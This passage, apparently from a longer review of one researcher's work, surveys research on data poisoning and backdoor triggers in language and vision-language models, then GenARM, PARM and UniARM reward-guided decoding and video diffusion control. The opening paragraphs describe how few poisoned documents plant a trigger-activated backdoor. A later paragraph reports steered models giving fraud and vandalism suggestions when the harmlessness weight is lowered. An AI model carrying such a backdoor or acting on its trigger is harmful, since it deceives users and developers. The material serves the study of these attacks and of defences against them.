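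The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data comes from text models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The number also mattered far more than the share when the team fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

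Larger models are not clearly safer either. *PoisonForge* (2026) found that text models with 2 to 32 billion parameters were consistently vulnerable to poisoning during fine-tuning, and that their vulnerability had no clear relationship to size. The poisoned models' scores on standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original models' scores, much as in Shadowcast. Among vision-language models, Jian and Yang found the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL easier to attack on traffic lights and the 8-billion-parameter version easier to attack on cars.

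If Souly and colleagues' result carries over, Shadowcast's small dataset is less of a weakness than it seems. It may not carry over, because a made-up trigger phrase like theirs rarely occurs in clean text, so extra clean data does little to counteract the poison. Shadowcast's false answers are about ordinary subjects, and a larger dataset would probably include correctly captioned photographs of Trump, each of which would work against the attack.

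Other results also suggest that clean data has some effect. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and *Phantom Transfer* reports that mixing in clean data can weaken an attack if the defender has enough trusted data. The number of poisoned examples needed also varies with the kind of training. In Jian and Yang's experiment, 2% of the data was roughly 250 poisoned pairs, about five times as many as Shadowcast needed in 2024. Even so, Shadowcast's approach succeeded on only one Trump photograph in eight. A direct test for Shadowcast would keep the 50 poisoned pairs fixed and add increasing amounts of clean data, including accurate pictures of the target.

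## Steering text and video generation

Shadowcast changes a model's behavior by corrupting its training data. GenARM, Xu's 2024 alignment method, instead steers a model as it generates text, without changing its weights. Xu's later video work also steers large generative models, but fine-tunes them first.

### Why unfinished answers are hard to score

Steering a language model token by token requires scoring each candidate token while the answer is still incomplete, but an ordinary reward model is trained only on pairs of finished answers. For example, if a user asks how to deal with people who disagree with them and the answer so far is "An effective way is to", the rest might recommend patience or cruelty.

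Some earlier methods, such as ARGS, apply the ordinary reward model to the unfinished answer. Transfer-Q instead extends the answer from each candidate token and scores the longer text. In the version Xu and colleagues tested, it extends each of 10 candidates by 20 tokens, so it generates about 200 tokens to choose one. The text it scores is often still incomplete.

### A reward for every token

A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per token. GenARM gives the reward the same form:

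r(x, y) = Σₜ log πᵣ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, yₜ is its t-th token, and πᵣ is the probability the reward model assigns to that token. Xu and colleagues call this model an autoregressive reward model. It has the same architecture as an ordinary language model, so it can score every possible next token in one pass.

The training data are the usual pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each pair, the algorithm adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each answer and subtracts the rejected answer's total from the preferred answer's. The loss is −log σ(βᵣ × difference), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and βᵣ is a fixed setting. The loss falls as the difference grows. The data contain no labels for individual tokens, so the model has to learn from many pairs which tokens make an answer better.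 In one example, a reward model trained for harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel". Training took only about 4% longer than for an ordinary reward model of similar size.

### Choosing the next token

Standard preference training looks for a distribution over responses that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model, the language model before steering. A number β sets the penalty for moving away. The best distribution has a known form: multiply the base model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Because GenARM's reward is a log probability, e^(r/β) is simply the reward model's probability raised to the power 1/β. GenARM applies the same formula to one token at a time:

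new probability ∝ base probability × (reward probability)^(1/β)

The sign ∝ means that the software divides by the total so the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose only three tokens could come next in the answer about disagreement.

| Next token | Base model | Reward model | Result with β = 1 | Result with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ignore" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| "respect" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
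| "ask" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

When β is 1, the three products are 0.05, 0.18 and 0.06, and dividing each by their sum, 0.29, gives the fourth column. The base model's most probable choice drops to last place. When β is 2, the reward model has less influence, and "ignore" remains a likely choice.

GenARM multiplies two models' probabilities for the same token, so both models need the same vocabulary. Xu and colleagues always paired models from one family. GenARM also needs the base model's token probabilities, so an outsider couldn't apply it to a commercial model that returns only finished text.

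### What the theorem covers

Xu and colleagues proved that requiring the reward to be a log probability rules out no useful reward. Under this requirement, the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, whereas an ordinary reward model can output any numbers. But subtracting log Σ e^(r(x, z)) from any reward r(x, y), where z runs over every possible response to the prompt, gives the log of a probability distribution. The subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, so it shifts the reward of every response equally. Preferences and the best distribution in preference training depend only on differences between rewards, so the shift changes neither.

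The theorem concerns distributions over whole responses, but GenARM's sampling rule rescales the probabilities at every token, which generally gives a different result. In a two-token example with β = 1, both models give the opening tokens A and B equal probability. After A, the base model gives two possible endings probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the reward model gives them 10% and 90%. After B, both models give two endings equal probability. Under the formula for whole responses, answers would start with A only about 26% of the time, because neither answer that starts with A has a high probability under both models. Under GenARM's rule, they would start with A half the time, because the first step uses only the probabilities of the opening tokens.

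Despite this gap, GenARM's rule could produce any distribution over responses that the base model could generate, given the right token scores. Those scores would depend on the base model, but GenARM trains its reward model without reference to one. Xu and colleagues also cite a theory that people's preferences reflect how far each choice falls short of the best one. If that assumption about how people judge answers holds, the learned token scores already take later consequences into account, which would reduce the problem.

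### Results against direct training

The obvious alternative is DPO (direct preference optimization), which fine-tunes the language model itself on preference pairs. Xu and colleagues compared the two using LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, and a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used 300 prompts, limited answers to 128 tokens, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The comparison also includes CARDS, an earlier method that generates short segments of text and selects among them with an ordinary reward model.

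| Method | Wins against DPO | Ties | Losses | Seconds per 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | 7.3 |

GenARM's lead over DPO is about nine prompts out of 300, too few to show that it is better. The evidence does support the paper's more modest claim that GenARM matches DPO. GenARM's advantage over the other steering methods is much clearer. Against ARGS, which takes about as long to run, it won on 65% of prompts and lost on 26%.

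The timings leave out DPO, which would probably be faster because a model trained with DPO runs alone, while GenARM has to run a reward model alongside the base model for every token. In exchange for this extra computation, GenARM avoids training the large model.

### A small model guiding a large one

That trade-off looks most favorable when the base model is much larger than the reward model. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model with 7 billion parameters and used it to guide three versions of Tulu 2, a 2023 model, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used AlpacaEval 2, an automated test with 805 prompts, to measure how often each model's answers beat those of the smallest Tulu 2. GenARM did better than DPO at the smallest size and nearly matched it at the middle one. At 70 billion parameters, it recovered more than 70% of DPO's improvement without training the large model.

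The size of this benefit depends on the opponent. When the team compared the same answers with GPT-4's, GenARM recovered just over 60% of the improvement after correcting for answer length and 50% without the correction. Best-of-N, which generates 16 answers and keeps the one that an ordinary reward model scores highest, lost to GenARM in every direct comparison but did better than GenARM against GPT-4 on the length-corrected measure. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-N's shorter answers. A single win rate from an automated judge is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

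All the base models are about three years old, and their developers had fine-tuned them on example answers but not on preferences. The models therefore had more to gain from a reward model than current models, which have usually had extensive preference training. Language models judged the answers in every experiment, so the results don't show how much people would prefer GenARM's answers.

### Changing the balance during use

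GenARM can use several reward models at once, each with its own weight. It multiplies the base model's probability by each reward model's probability raised to the power αᵢ/β, where αᵢ is the weight on preference i. Adjusting two weights therefore changes the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining.

In one example, Xu and colleagues asked language models how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness suggested using the president's profile photo, and one trained only for harmlessness refused. GenARM, with the two goals weighted equally, warned about impersonation and suggested a parody account. Across 500 prompts, GenARM achieved better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than blending the parameters of two specialized models, and did about as well as a method that retrains the language model for each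 balance.

The scores from separately trained reward models can also cancel each other out. Suppose the scores in the earlier table came from a helpfulness model, and a harmlessness model scored the same three tokens 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. If each model has a weight of one half and β is 1, the tokens' probabilities are about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, almost the same as with no steering.

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), on which Xu was third author, replaced the separate models with one that takes the desired weight of each preference as an input. Each training step draws a random set of these weights and trains the model to satisfy the preferences in those proportions. Some of the trainable parameters are the same for every set of weights, and others change with it.

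Lin and colleagues compared the methods by using other reward models to score answers at many settings. One measure, hypervolume, is larger when a method offers good answers across a wide range of trade-offs. On helpfulness and harmlessness, PARM scored 113.4 and GenARM 99.3. The other measure is higher when answers score well on whatever the weights emphasize, and PARM's lead there was proportionally much larger, at 2.59 to 0.80. The comparison may understate what GenARM can do, because Lin and colleagues used weights that always added up to one, whereas Xu and colleagues had let the harmlessness weight rise to five times the maximum helpfulness weight. Lin and colleagues also trained PARM for two passes over the data and GenARM's models for one.

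Lin and colleagues describe PARM as *k* times faster than GenARM with *k* preferences, but the measured gain was smaller. With three preferences, PARM took 39.0 seconds to generate 512 tokens, and GenARM took 48.4. The reward models in that test had only 1.1 billion parameters, while the base model had 7 billion, so running one reward model instead of three saved little time.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) changed the design again in *UniARM*, which Xu did not co-author. They argue that PARM's parameters for different preferences interfere with one another. UniARM computes one set of features for all preferences, then scales and shifts them according to the preference weights. The team reran the older methods under its own settings, so the scores it reports aren't directly comparable with PARM's published ones.

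| Base model | Measure | GenARM | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | Hypervolume | 97.7 | 109.0 | 129.2 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | Match to the weights | 1.78 | 2.75 | 3.58 |
| Alpaca, 65 billion parameters | Hypervolume | 111.7 | 120.9 | 131.8 |
| Alpaca, 65 billion parameters | Match to the weights | 1.99 | 3.52 | 3.76 |

UniARM's advantage over PARM shrinks with the larger base model, especially in how well the answers match the weights. In a separate test with 7-billion-parameter reward models and three preferences, UniARM and PARM both took 8.7 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 18.6 seconds for GenARM. Xie and colleagues also used reward models to label training pairs, so UniARM may score well with such models partly because it learned to imitate them. Alpaca dates from 2023, so even the 2026 results are weak evidence about current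 models.

Adjustable weights also let a user turn harmlessness down. With the harmlessness weight at zero, a model guided by PARM listed ways to commit insurance fraud. With the weight at 10%, a model guided by UniARM suggested starting a small fire to vandalize a classroom. A company offering this control to the public would have to set a minimum harmlessness weight.

### Moving the noise in a video model

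Xu's video papers from Eyeline are about creative control and are not presented as safety research. They use video diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains. Normally, the noise in one frame is unrelated to the noise in the next. *Go-with-the-Flow*, by Burgert and colleagues with Xu as second author, instead makes the noise move the way the finished video should move.

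They use optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture shifts between frames, to move the noise. They then fine-tune a video model on about four million videos, each paired with noise that follows the video's own motion. The model learns to make objects move with the noise. Its architecture stays the same, and generating a video takes no more time or memory than before.

Moving the noise is difficult because, within each frame, its values should still follow a bell curve and neighboring pixels should remain unrelated. Ordinary methods of stretching an image break both conditions. When part of the picture expands, one noise value has to cover several pixels, so the algorithm adds fresh randomness to keep them from becoming copies. When part of the picture shrinks, several values merge, and the algorithm rescales the mixture to restore its normal spread. Burgert and colleagues proved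 that the resulting noise keeps the required properties. The algorithm works from one frame to the next, which makes it fast enough for training on millions of videos.

A user can cut out an object in a picture and drag it along a path, or copy the movement from an existing video. Mixing in ordinary noise loosens the control, which helps when the user's path is only a rough guide. In a study with 40 participants, the method won 82% of the comparisons on dragging objects. It did less well at copying motion into a scene described only by text, where an earlier method that needs no fine-tuning followed the original movement more closely.

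### Keeping a person's appearance consistent

When the camera moves around an actor, a video model given only one photograph has to infer how the actor looks from other angles. To address this in *Virtually Being*, Xu's first-author video paper, Xu and colleagues filmed two people, using 75 synchronized cameras for faces and 160 for whole bodies. They turned the recordings into moving 3D reconstructions, which they could film with a virtual camera along any path. This gave them 256 training videos of each person with exactly known camera positions, plus 128 versions with altered lighting.

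In the first stage of training, the model learns from general footage how to follow camera paths. In the second, it learns the particular person from the new videos. Each person has a unique token, which the user includes in a prompt to make that person appear. The team also fine-tuned the Go-with-the-Flow model in this way, so that a chosen person could perform the movements of someone in an existing video.

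Nineteen participants compared Virtually Being with five other methods and chose it 81.3% of the time for preserving the person's identity. The extra viewpoints account for part of this advantage. On an automated measure of facial similarity, the full method scored 0.351, the same method trained only on front views scored 0.327, and the best of the other methods scored 0.301. The main tests involved only the two people filmed, and each new person requires further fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues note that the underlying video model's resolution is too low to use much of the detail in the recordings.

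*Vista4D: Video Reshooting with 4D Point Clouds*, a 2026 paper Xu co-authored, works from an existing video instead of a studio recording. A 4D point cloud is a set of points in space that changes over time. Eyeline Labs has released the code, models and data, and lists the paper as a highlight of CVPR 2026, a major computer vision conference.
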